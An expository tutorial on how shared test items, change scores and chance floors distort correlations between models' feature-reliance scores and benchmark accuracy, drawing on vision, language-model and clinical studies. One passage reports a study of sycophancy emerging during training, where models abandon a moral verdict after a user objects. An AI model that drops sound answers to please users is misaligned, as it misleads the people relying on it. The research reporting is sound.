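# Scoring interpretability measures and model accuracy on the same test items

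## Feature reliance, accuracy and the items they are scored on

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, called items, on which researchers compare AI models. An item may be a question, a sentence or an image, and benchmark accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. A model that picks the right option may use knowledge of the subject, or it may tend to pick long options on a question whose right option happens to be long. To distinguish these cases, researchers also measure feature reliance. A feature is any property of the input that a model may use, such as the texture of an object or the length of an answer option. Feature reliance is how much the model's answers depend on that property, rather than just coincide with it. A cue is a feature that points to one particular answer.

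Whether a model's reliance on a feature is an error depends on how informative the feature is. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had language models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first, then changed some fields of one patient's record to the values that patient would have had as a member of another social group. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices shifted by 24 percentage points when those fields carried no information about risk, and by 21 points when they carried a good deal. A statistical model fitted to the same examples shifted by 23 points in the informative case, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance was about right there but almost entirely error when the fields were uninformative.

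Option length is a convenient example of a feature because models respond to it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, lengthened answer options in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, without adding hints. Lengthening the right option raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 60.3% to 89.0%, and lengthening a wrong one cut it to 36.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed far less, from 85.2% to 89.7% with the right option lengthened and to 83.3% with a wrong one lengthened. Option length also affects models that read images. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, wrote four-option questions about photographs and varied only which options were long. On bird photographs, with the species named in every option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.7% when the right option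 was the short one and 85.2% when it was the long one.

In an invented study that will serve as a running example, thirty language models answer the same 400 four-option questions. The feature is "this option is the longest". Every question has exactly one longest option, which is correct on 100 of the 400 questions, as expected by chance. Each model gets an accuracy score and a reliance score, which is meant to estimate how much it relies on length. Across the thirty models, the two scores have a correlation coefficient of −0.6, on a scale from −1 to +1 that summarises how closely they move together. Models with higher reliance scores tend to be less accurate, but this correlation alone does not show that relying on length lowers accuracy.

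### Why researchers correlate the two

One reason to compare interpretability measures with accuracy is to learn whether a mechanism (the computation by which a model reaches its answer) helps or hurts. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image models seem to rely on texture. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) describe how several groups tried to reduce such differences through training, hoping that more human-like models would cope better with unfamiliar images. They tested this premise on 48 models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. The more a model relied on shape, the lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the standard test collection for image classifiers.

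Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, had earlier found a correlation of the opposite sign, +0.45, between shape preference and ImageNet accuracy across 624 models of many architectures. Both studies scored shape preference on the same kind of test image, so the results probably differ because the studies used different models. Oliveira and colleagues note that a very strong shape preference had previously appeared only in models trained on unconventional images, usually with lower accuracy, and the pool of 48 includes such models. Even among the 624 models, the correlation varies by architecture, from +0.78 for ResNeXt models to indistinguishable from zero for vision transformers.

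The other motive is to find out whether a measure tracks anything real. Some language models develop attention heads (components that determine how much each word draws on every other word) that specialise in grammatical relations. If that specialisation matters for grammar, training runs with more of it should do better on grammar tests. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed and found no correlation between the two. They took this as a reason to be sceptical about what the heads do.

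### Four families of reliance score

The oldest family of measures removes the feature and records the loss of accuracy. In the length study, a researcher would rewrite all options to equal length and subtract the new accuracy from the old. A statistical version replaces the feature's value on each item with the value from another item drawn at random, and leaves everything else unchanged. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) traces this version to Breiman's work on random forests and its generalisation by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. Reliance is then the prediction error after the swap, which can be compared with the error before it. Vebman proves that, for the best possible predictor and squared error, the swap never reduces the error, and leaves it unchanged exactly when the feature adds nothing to the average prediction once the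 other variables are known. But a real model's accuracy can rise when a misleading feature is removed, so a score of this kind can be negative.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to photographs. They blur the images to remove texture, shuffle patches to break up shape, or remove the colour, then divide the remaining accuracy by the original accuracy.

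A second approach uses items on which two features point to different answers. The best-known set consists of 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with a dog's fur. Oliveira and colleagues give the score as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The fraction excludes images on which the model names neither object. In the length study, the 300 questions whose longest option is wrong are natural conflict items. The researcher can count how often a model picks the longest option on these questions and how often it picks the right one.

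Other scores record whether an answer changes after an intervention on the input. *Belief-Sim* (2026) uses the simplest of these, the "flip rate", which is the share of examples whose predicted label changes when someone removes or alters the feature. A flip counts if the model moves from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or between two wrong answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, add a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong, and report how often the model switches to B, counting only the items it answered correctly without the cue. Wu and Xiao's score also belongs here, since it is the change in the probability of choosing a patient after the switch of fields.

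The last family of measures is computed from the model's internals. Gupta and colleagues identify attention heads that tend to attend to the letter of the option the cue suggests, and compute the share of items on which such a head attends most strongly to that letter. They treat this share as only descriptive, since a head may attend to a letter simply because the model is about to choose it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also uses attention patterns as a score, to predict which rule a small model will follow on unfamiliar inputs.

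### Models, checkpoints and items

A correlation needs many cases. In this literature the cases may be models, checkpoints or items, and the choice changes what the coefficient can mean.

When each model is treated as one data point, it contributes one accuracy score and one reliance score, as in the length study. Models differ in size, data and training, so a correlation between the scores may reflect any of these. Accuracy may also vary too little across models to show a correlation with reliance. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes 15 copies of one image model, trained from different random seeds, that finished with similar accuracy but quite different preferences for shape. Wu and Xiao likewise report a condition in which reliance varies by 16.7 points across models while accuracy varies by about two.

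A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training, and a series of checkpoints shows when a behaviour develops. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tracks the accuracy of the open model OLMo 2 on negated prompts during training, and finds that it drops sharply early on, then recovers and settles. The paper suggests that a shortcut towards the affirmative answer forms during the drop. However, checkpoints of one model are not independent cases. Any two scores that both rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

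Reliance and error can also be compared across items within a single model, to test whether the model gets wrong the items on which it responds most to a feature. Wu and Xiao find a modest link. A model responds more strongly to the switched fields on pairs of patients it ranks wrongly, with a mean correlation of +0.22. Across their experimental conditions, error and reliance correlate at +0.26 after adjusting for the number of fields, but the interval runs from −0.12 to +0.56.

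An average can hide differences between items. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. It gave each model a ready-made verdict on a moral question and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after a user objected than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the average effect rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. Yet in the three histories the paper plots in detail, knowing which items a pretraining checkpoint yielded on removed at most 15% of the remaining error in predicting which items the released model would yield on. The overall amount of yielding was largely in place by that checkpoint, but the particular items the model would yield on were not yet settled.

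The grammar study by Chen and colleagues shows how much it matters whether the comparison is between heads, seeds or checkpoints. Earlier work on single trained models had shown that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. Across seeds, the amount of specialisation did not correlate with grammatical ability. Across checkpoints, specialisation appeared abruptly and grammatical ability followed soon after. Order in time is weak evidence of cause, so the team retrained models with a penalty on the specialised attention. The grammatical abilities then failed to emerge, which is stronger evidence than any of the correlations.

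### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats the measurement. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues apply this distinction to tools that mark which parts of a recording mattered to a model's decision. They trained nine versions of a speech model from different seeds, all at least 99% accurate, and compared the fifth of each recording that a tool marked as most important for each version. For most combinations of tool and input format, the parts marked for two versions overlapped by less than 60%. The team assumes that the nine models use the same features, and so attributes the disagreement to unreliable tools. If the models use different features, some of the disagreement reflects real differences between them.

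The natural way to repeat a measurement based on test items is to use a fresh set of items. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a random 400 of them, its accuracy will typically be about 2.3 points too high or too low, and this gap is its sampling error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores between models that would reappear on new questions. If the thirty models' accuracies on all such questions have a standard deviation of ten points, and their sampling errors are independent of one another, reliability is about 0.95. If the standard deviation is only 2.3 points, reliability is about one half. The same questions can therefore distinguish models much less reliably when their accuracies are similar.

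Validity is harder to quantify. Feature reliance is what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains, for language-model benchmarks, that one test of validity is whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing and not with measures of different things. Reliance scores do not always pass this test. In the classic result, convolutional networks, a common type of image model, classified images with conflicting shape and texture by their texture. Burgert and colleagues removed features instead, and a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shape. They argue that a model may favour the more conspicuous feature when two conflict and still depend mostly on the other in ordinary photographs. They also criticise the conflict images, whose "texture"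 includes colour and pieces of outline and covers the background as well as the object.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines criteria for judging whether a set of words explains a model's answer. Under one criterion, deleting the chosen words should greatly lower the model's score for that answer. Under another, keeping only those words should lower the score only slightly. The two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A researcher could compute either one with perfect reliability, so consistency cannot settle the disagreement.

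*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by the particular question, such as confusing wording, from errors caused by temporary circumstances, such as a tired participant. Question-specific errors matter most when two scores are based on the same questions, because one odd question can then affect both.

### The question for the thirty models

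A study that computes accuracy and reliance from the same items has a shared-item design. One that uses items that do not overlap has a separate-item design. The invented study took both numbers from the same 400 questions and got a correlation of −0.6. What, besides the models' mechanism, could have produced it? The candidates are:

- sampling error common to the two scores
- a reliance score calculated from accuracy
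- agreement between answers that rises with accuracy
- heads or questions chosen after a look at the model's answers
- the share of items on which the feature points to the right answer

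## How shared sampling error creates a correlation

Suppose a model happens to have seen several of the length study's 400 questions during training. Its accuracy is then higher than it would be on all questions of that kind. Because it has learned these answers, it is also less likely to pick the longest option, so its reliance score is too low. A different sample of questions would favour a different model. Across the thirty models, these chance differences produce a negative correlation even if reliance on length is unrelated to accuracy.

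### Splitting a score into three parts

Let A(m, i) be 1 if model m answers item i correctly and 0 if it does not. Let R(m, i) be what the same item contributes to the model's reliance score, for instance 1 if the model picks the longest option and 0 if it picks another. Each splits into three parts:

A(m, i) = a(m) + d(i) + e(m, i)

R(m, i) = r(m) + s(i) + f(m, i)

The model mean a(m) is the accuracy that model m would have on all items of this kind. The item effect d(i) is how much easier item i is than the average item, for models in general. The residual e(m, i) is whatever remains, such as the advantage model m has if it has seen item i before. The terms r, s and f have the same roles for reliance. By construction, the residuals average to zero over all items for each model and over all models for each item.

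A residual can count as noise in a model's score even if it never changes. For example, a model that always picks its highest-scoring option gives the same answer to question 17 every time, so its residual on that question is fixed. The noise comes from the choice of questions, because a new set would probably not include question 17.

Averaging over the n items in the test set gives the two scores that a researcher actually has:

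accuracy score of m = a(m) + average d + average e(m)

reliance score of m = r(m) + average s + average f(m)

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means, and their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (SDs). If every model answers the same items, "average d" is the same for every model, and so is "average s". Both terms therefore drop out of the deviations from the mean, and the covariance across models comes from the model means and the averaged residuals.

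The product of the two averaged residuals consists of n × n smaller products, each pairing one accuracy residual with one reliance residual, all divided by n². If the researcher drew the items independently, pairs from different items average to zero. The n pairs from the same item do not. Call their average c, the residual covariance. Their total is nc, and dividing by n² leaves c/n. The model means do not covary with the residuals, which average to zero for every model. So the expected covariance over many possible draws of items is

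observed covariance = true covariance + c/n.

The variances grow in the same way. The variance of the accuracy scores is the variance of a(m) plus the variance of e divided by n, and likewise for reliance.

The same counting applies when the two scores share only some items. If the accuracy score uses p items, the reliance score uses q items, and k items are in both, then only k of the p × q products contribute to the extra term, which is kc/(pq). This equals c/n when both scores use the same n items and zero when they share none.

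Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive the corresponding result for laboratory measurements. In their model, each measured concentration is the sum of a true value, an error of its own, and an error it shares with the other measurement. The observed covariance is the true covariance plus the variance of the shared error if that error moves both measurements in the same direction, or minus that variance if it moves them in opposite directions. Their formula has no n because each sample has a single reading.

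### Where item difficulty comes back

Difficulty no longer cancels if each model answers its own random selection of questions. A model that happens to draw easy questions gets a high accuracy score and probably a low score for relying on length. The item effects then vary from model to model, which adds Cov(d, s)/n to the covariance between the two scores.

Two models' reliance scores can be based on different items without anyone planning it, even if both models saw the same test set. A model may time out on some questions or refuse to answer them. Some reliance scores, including the shape-bias fraction and the cue test used by Gupta and colleagues, also leave out items depending on the model's answers.

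Difficulty also affects the covariance when the units are items, as in Wu and Xiao's finding that a model responds more to the switched fields on pairs of patients it ranks wrongly. Within one model, a(m) and r(m) are constant, so they drop out. The covariance across items is the covariance of d and s plus c, and neither term is divided by n. Adding items makes the estimate more precise but doesn't shrink either term. Averaging each item's results over several models does shrink c, because their residuals partly cancel, but the covariance of d and s remains. That covariance may reflect a real property of the questions. Hard questions may lead models both to err and to fall back on a superficial feature, in which case removing the feature would not necessarily make the answers right.

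### From 100 items to 1,000

Suppose the feature is a key word in the question that helps models answer correctly, and the reliance score records whether deleting it changes a model's answer. A model that uses the word on a given question tends to answer correctly and to change its answer after the deletion, so the residuals of the two measures correlate positively. In this example, their correlation is 0.5 and each has an SD of 0.45. The models' true accuracy and true reliance each have an SD of 0.03 (three percentage points), and the correlation between them is zero.

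With 100 items, the true variance of each score is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the noise variance is 0.45²/100 = 0.002025. The residual covariance between the scores is 0.5 × 0.45²/100 = 0.0010125. The expected correlation is therefore 0.0010125 / (0.0009 + 0.002025), or about 0.35. With 1,000 items, the noise variance falls to 0.0002025 and the expected correlation to about 0.09.

Reliability gives a shorter way to write this. If both scores have the same reliability, then

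expected correlation = reliability × true correlation + (1 − reliability) × residual correlation.

The observed correlation is a weighted average of the true correlation and the correlation between the residuals. If the two scores differ in reliability, the weight on the true correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, and the weight on the residual correlation is the square root of the product of their noise shares, where a score's noise share is 1 minus its reliability. The table applies the formula to several test sizes. Its last column shows a case, discussed later, in which the true correlation is positive and the residual correlation is negative.

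| Items | Noise SD of each score (points) | Reliability | Expected correlation: true 0, residual +0.5 | Expected correlation: true +0.5, residual −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| 225 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

A residual SD of 0.45 is close to the worst case. The right-or-wrong results of a model with 70% accuracy have a total SD of 0.46, and some of that variation comes from item difficulty, which cancels. If difficulty made up half of the variance, the residual SD would be about 0.32, and the expected correlation with 100 items would be 0.27 instead of 0.35.

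Testing more models does not correct the correlation. With thirty models and 100 items, the correlation in a single study would usually fall between 0 and 0.63. With three thousand models, it would fall very close to 0.35, which is still wrong. A significance test or confidence interval computed across models does not reveal the problem, because both describe the scatter around the expected value, and the expected value itself is wrong.

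### Links that shared error hides or reverses

Shared error can move the weighted average in either direction, although people often describe it as inflating correlations. Suppose the true correlation between accuracy and reliance is +0.5 and the correlation between their residuals is −0.5. With 100 items the expected correlation is −0.19, so the estimate would tend to have the wrong sign. At 225 items the two parts cancel, and the expected correlation is zero despite the real link. At 1,000 items the sign is right, but the expected correlation is still only 0.32. If the residual correlation equals the true one, the expected correlation is right at any test size, because the shared error exactly offsets the shrinkage that noise causes.

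The length study should have negative residual correlations. On the 300 questions whose longest option is wrong, a model that picks the longest option cannot be right. If a model answers 70% of these questions correctly and picks the longest option on 15%, and the questions are equally difficult, the two results have a correlation of −0.64 across questions. Saccenti and colleagues describe a similar effect in chemistry. When software divides two overlapping peaks of fixed total area, any area it wrongly adds to one peak, it takes from the other. Shared errors in their field can also create positive correlations, for instance when a mistake in preparing a sample raises or lowers everything measured in it.

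Shared error can reverse the sign of a correlation, as Li and Ni (2026) show with a simulation in *Measured or Real?*. They simulated a moving point that, in most settings, tended to keep going in the same direction, and added noise to each recorded position. If one position is recorded too far along, the step into it looks too long and the step out of it too short. Correlating successive steps within one recording therefore made persistent movement look as if it kept turning back. Over 27 settings, the estimates missed the true persistence by 0.44 on average. Li and Ni then took each step from one recording and the next step from a second recording with independent noise. After they corrected for the remaining noise, the average error was 0.0007.

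### Two scores from one training run

Li and Ni also measured shared error in real models, though the error came from a shared training run and not a shared set of items. They trained an image classifier eight times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. For each of the 50,000 training images, they computed two scores that people use to decide which images are hard: the size of the model's prediction error early in training, and how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. They wanted the average of each score for each image over all possible seeds, so any one run's deviation from that average was error. The errors of the two scores from the same seed correlated at +0.28.

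The earlier derivation also applies with the roles exchanged, so that images are the units and the researcher averages over seeds. If both scores come from the same K runs, the covariance across images gains the error covariance divided by K, just as the covariance across models gained c/n. Adding a third or fourth training run reduces this extra term, but using more images does not, even with fifty thousand of them.

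Li and Ni simulated two scores with a true correlation of 0.7, measured over the same two seeds. Each score had a reliability of 0.5 in a single run. They corrected the observed correlation for noise in the standard way, dividing it by the reliability. A correlation of 0.3 between the two scores' errors raised the corrected estimate by 0.15, and one of 0.6 raised it by 0.29. This excess halved each time the number of seeds doubled.

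The weighted average gives nearly the same numbers. Averaging two seeds raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67. With an error correlation of 0.3, the expected correlation before correction is 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.57. That is below the true value of 0.7, so a researcher who looks only at the raw figure might think the shared error is harmless. Correcting for reliability by dividing by 0.67 gives 0.85, which is 0.15 too high. With an error correlation of 0.6, the corrected value is 0.30 too high.

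The effect on the real image scores was smaller. Li and Ni's corrected correlation was 0.94 when both scores came from the same two seeds and 0.88 when each came from a different seed, a difference of 0.06. The single-run reliabilities were 0.58 for the early error and 0.84 for the fluctuation, which, with an error correlation of 0.28, imply an excess of about 0.05. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because even with the scores on separate seeds, a simpler version of the correction gave correlations from 0.89 to 0.98 depending on how four seeds were divided between the scores.

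Whether a shared run is a source of error depends on what a study is about. Li and Ni wanted to know how hard an image is for this kind of model in general, so a quirk of one run was noise. Chen and colleagues asked whether runs with more specialised attention heads were better at grammar. They were studying the differences between runs, so both measurements had to come from each run. If the head measurement and the grammar score both depend on which sentences happened to be in the test, their comparison needs to use separate sentences for each measurement.

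### Short forms, full forms and shared questions

In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, Spearman (1910) recalled having pointed out a few years earlier that "accidental" errors of measurement largely affect how closely two series of measurements appear to correspond. Errors that are independent of each other attenuate the correlation, shrinking it towards zero. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* illustrates this with 200 simulated people whose true scores on two tasks come from a population with a correlation of 0.7. After independent noise is added, the sample correlation is 0.41. Spearman's remedy was to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

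Raykov, Marcoulides and Patelis point out that the correction for attenuation, like several other basic results of test theory, is not valid when the errors of two tests correlate. In the worked example with 100 items, the true correlation is zero, the expected observed correlation is 0.35, and the reliability is 0.31. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives 1.12, which is impossible for a correlation. With 1,000 items the error is small, but the correction still moves the estimate away from zero, from 0.09 to 0.11.

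Correlated errors are easiest to see when a psychologist shortens a test. The easiest way to check whether the short form can replace the full one is to give people the full test once and calculate both scores from that sitting. A lucky guess on a short-form question then raises both scores. The residuals on the shared questions are identical, so their correlation is exactly 1. Suppose everybody guesses at random on a 40-question test, so that neither the full score nor the short-form score measures anything. A short form made of 10 of the questions still correlates with the full score at √(10/40) = 0.5.

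Levy published a formula in 1967 for removing the error that the two forms share. According to *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error* (2008), investigators had based the correction on full-scale scores instead of the subtest data it required, which lowered the correlation too far. The article offers a modified equation.

Aubry and Bourdin (2018), in *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children*, used a modified version of Levy's formula in their search for a quick screening test. They built short forms of two or four subtests from a standard intelligence test for children, and noted that measurement error common to the short and the full form artificially raises the correlation between them. Leaving aside an adjustment for the spread of scores in the sample, their correction is

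corrected correlation = observed correlation − (1 − reliability of short form) × (SD of short-form sum / SD of full sum).

The subtracted term is the shared error, which has the same form as c/n. Noise still shrinks the result as usual, so the result estimates what two separate sittings would give.

The best pair of subtests had a reliability of 0.877 and a corrected correlation of 0.79 with the full score. The paper does not report the correlation before correction. If the test's ten subtests correlate with one another at about 0.4, the formula lowers the correlation by only about 0.03. Intelligence subtests contain many questions and people differ widely on them, so the pair and the full test share little error. The correction would be much larger for a short form that measured people poorly.

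Questionnaires can also share items. If a depression scale and an anxiety scale share a question about sleep and each person answers it once, a careless answer changes both totals. The term kc/(pq) applies, where k is the number of shared questions. Most shared-item studies of AI models fall between this case and the case of independent errors. A model's accuracy and its reliance on length are different measurements of its answer to a question, so their residuals are related but not identical.

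Raykov and colleagues warn that standard covariance analysis cannot test whether the errors of two measures correlate if the measures cannot be broken into parts, estimate the same true score and have equal error variances. With benchmarks, researchers can usually estimate c because they have the result for every model on every item. They subtract the model means and the item means from each table of results, multiply the accuracy residuals by the matching reliance residuals, and average the products, with the usual small adjustment for having estimated the means. Subtracting c/n from the observed covariance then removes the shared sampling error. This method requires that the reliance score be a plain average over items and that every model has answered all of them. Scoring accuracy and reliance on separate halves of the items avoids the need to estimate c.

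### When a large benchmark is large enough

A natural objection is that modern benchmarks contain thousands of questions, so c/n must be tiny. It is tiny in absolute terms, but the correlation depends on how it compares with the true differences between models. In the worked example, keeping the spurious correlation below 0.05 takes about nine times the ratio of the residual variance to the true variance:

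| True SD across models, on each score | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 180 |
| 3 points | about 2,000 |
| 1 point | about 18,000 |

The objection is right when the models range from very weak to very strong, and even a few hundred questions are enough in that case. It fails when the models have nearly equal accuracy. The typical case is copies of one architecture trained from different seeds, which researchers like because size and training data are held constant. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, has 2,365 four-option test questions, which would be enough for an accuracy spread of three points but far too few for a spread of one. OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, has only 500 test questions, so Li and Ni took their items from its training pool instead.

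A wide spread in the true values of either score reduces the spurious correlation, which depends on the product of the two scores' noise shares. If true reliance had an SD of 15 points instead of 3, the expected correlation with 100 items would fall from 0.35 to 0.12.

The relevant number of items, n, may also be smaller than the full benchmark. Studies often report results by subject or question type, and a category may contain only a hundred questions. If a researcher computes both accuracy and reliance on that category alone, n is 100. Computing accuracy on the full benchmark helps a good deal, even when the reliance items are among its questions. With reliance measured on 100 items and accuracy on all 2,365, the extra covariance is c/2,365 and the expected correlation in the worked example drops to 0.03. The effective n can also be smaller when several questions are about one passage,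 because they are not independent draws. A model that misreads the passage may miss all of them, so the number of passages is then a better guide to the effective n than the number of questions.

Shared sampling error may have contributed to the −0.6 correlation in the length study, but it is unlikely to have produced most of it. Suppose the thirty models' true accuracies and true reliance are uncorrelated and each have an SD of three points, and the residuals have an SD of 0.45 and correlate at −0.5. With 400 questions, the expected correlation is −0.18, and a sample of thirty models would reach −0.6 less than one time in a hundred. If the true accuracies instead have an SD of ten points, sampling error cannot push the expected correlation below −0.22, however noisy the reliance score is and however closely the errors are related.

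## Reliance scores calculated from accuracy

The oldest kind of reliance score measures how much accuracy a model loses when a researcher removes a feature. If accuracy is A with the feature intact and B without it, the loss is A − B. Correlating A − B with A to find out whether more reliant models are more accurate is a problem, because A appears in both quantities.

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) explains that mathematical coupling occurs when one variable is part of another. Here A is part of the loss, A − B, so a model with a high A also tends to have a large loss unless its B is equally high.

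Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images, then asked the same questions without the images. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average. Each model's drop is a natural measure of how much it relies on the images, so the data could be used to check whether the most accurate models rely on them most.

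### Deriving the correlation

The covariance of A with A − B is Var(A) − Cov(A, B), where Var is the variance. If r is the correlation between A and B, dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(A, A − B) = [SD(A) − r × SD(B)] / √[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2r × SD(A) × SD(B)].

If A and B are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between A and A − B is 1/√2, or about 0.71. So a researcher who paired each model's A with the B of a randomly chosen other model would still find a strong correlation. If the variances are equal but A and B have correlation r, the correlation between A and A − B is √[(1 − r)/2], which is 0.5 for r = 0.5 and about 0.22 for r = 0.9.

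A high r protects much less against a correlation between A and A − B if removing the feature brings the models' accuracies closer together. When SD(B) is smaller than SD(A), this correlation is at least √[1 − Var(B)/Var(A)], whatever r is. In Han and colleagues' data, the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 38.6 points with images to 18.5 without. If the standard deviations are roughly proportional to these ranges, SD(B) is about 0.48 times SD(A), and the correlation must be at least about 0.88.

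The numerator is positive whenever B rises by less than one point, on average, for each extra point of A. The sign of the correlation shows only this, and a plot of B against A shows it directly.

### From Pearson's ratios to stroke patients

In 1897, Karl Pearson showed that the ratios x/z and y/z correlate even when x, y and z are unrelated, because both ratios have the same denominator. If all three quantities vary by the same small percentage, the correlation is about 0.5. This can also happen when a researcher divides accuracy without texture and accuracy without shape by the same original accuracy, then correlates the two ratios.

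In *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021) attribute the 0.71 result to Oldham (1962). Doctors often ask whether patients who start out worse improve more, which means correlating a change with its starting value. According to Chiolero and colleagues, the patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to benefit most in many trials of blood-pressure drugs, but the association disappeared under more suitable analyses. In 1981 Archie distinguished four types of mathematical coupling in medical data. The most common was comparing a variable with another that was calculated from it.

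The debate has been most active in research on stroke recovery. Several studies reported that most patients regain about 70% of the function they lost, and that initial scores predict 80–90% or more of the variation in recovery. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, argued that these figures were probably inflated because recovery is calculated by subtracting the initial score from the later one. Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023), in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, defended the finding. Their defence depends on separating two things that the 0.71 example combines.

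### The noise in A and the true A

Splitting each accuracy into a true value and a sampling error, as before, gives the covariance two parts:

Cov(A, A − B) = [Var(true A) − Cov(true A, true B)] + [Var(error in A) − Cov(error in A, error in B)].

The second bracket is noise. If the test questions happen to be easy for a particular model, its A is too high and its loss, A − B, is usually too large. Some of this error cancels if B comes from altered versions of the same questions, because those are probably easy for the model too. If the errors in A and B have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, the error in A also correlates at 0.5 with the error in A − B, which is the residual correlation in the earlier worked example of shared sampling error.

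Chong and colleagues consider this part negligible in most stroke data. In their simulations, with recovery truly unrelated to the initial score, the correlation was about −0.2 when the error in the initial score varied half as much as the true scores, and −0.5 when it varied equally. The sign is negative because stroke researchers subtract the initial score from the later one. They expect real clinical measurements to contain less error than the simulated ones. Benchmarks may be less precise. With 400 questions and a three-point spread in true accuracy, the error varies about three-quarters as much as the true scores.

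To remove the part of the correlation caused by noise, the researcher measures accuracy again on new questions and correlates that second score with A − B from the old ones. Chiolero and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, a repeat measurement taken soon after the first, and note that noise in the repeat still attenuates the result.

Using new questions does not change the first bracket. If true A and true B were independent with equal variance, accuracy on a million fresh questions would still correlate at 0.71 with a precisely measured loss. Chong and colleagues say this part isn't a statistical artefact. If we call the loss Z, then A and Z are two correlated variables, and B, which equals A − Z, is the one that "contains" A. The correlation is the same in either notation, so they are right that having A on both sides doesn't make it spurious. There is still the question of why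 the true loss grows with true accuracy, and on a multiple-choice test the explanation is often mundane.

### The floor at 25%

Guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. A model with 30% accuracy can lose about 5 points before it reaches chance, while a model with 90% accuracy can lose 65.

Suppose a researcher deletes the question from each item of a four-option chemistry test and shows only the options, which give no clue to the answer. Every model's accuracy drops to 25%. A model that scored A% on the full items loses A − 25 points, so the correlation between the loss and A is exactly 1. This result shows only that every model needs to read the question, which the researcher already knew. The models may differ in accuracy, and therefore in loss, only because some know more chemistry.

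A milder removal has a milder version of the same effect. In this table, removing the feature takes away half of each model's margin above chance:

| A | B | Loss in points | B/A | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.5% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 42.5% | 17.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 57.5% | 32.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Hope and colleagues simulated stroke patients who all gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, and cut any score above 66 to 66. Recovery depended on the severity of the stroke only through that ceiling, yet initial score and recovery correlated at −0.90. The correlation was still −0.88 after the researchers shuffled the final scores among the patients.

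The way a benchmark is built may also create a floor. Han and colleagues removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone. That is good practice for a test of reading images, but it keeps every model's accuracy low without images. Better models then lose more accuracy when the images are removed, almost by construction.

### Dividing by accuracy

The usual response is to replace the difference with the ratio B/A. *CHAOS* (2025), a test of how well models read charts, argues for the ratio because a ten-point drop means something different for a model that started at 90% than for one that started at 40%. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio to compare systems that detect objects in photographs and describes it as independent of absolute performance, but also reports that it rises roughly in line with accuracy. Stronger detectors may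 well cope better with degraded images, but then the ratio is independent of accuracy only in the sense that it has no units.

Difference and ratio can also rank two models in opposite orders. Pixelating the images lowered the detection score of the smallest YOLO-World model in the study from 37.5 to 5.3, and the score of the largest from 47.5 to 12.6. The largest model lost more points (34.9 against 32.2) but kept a larger share of its original score (0.27 against 0.14).

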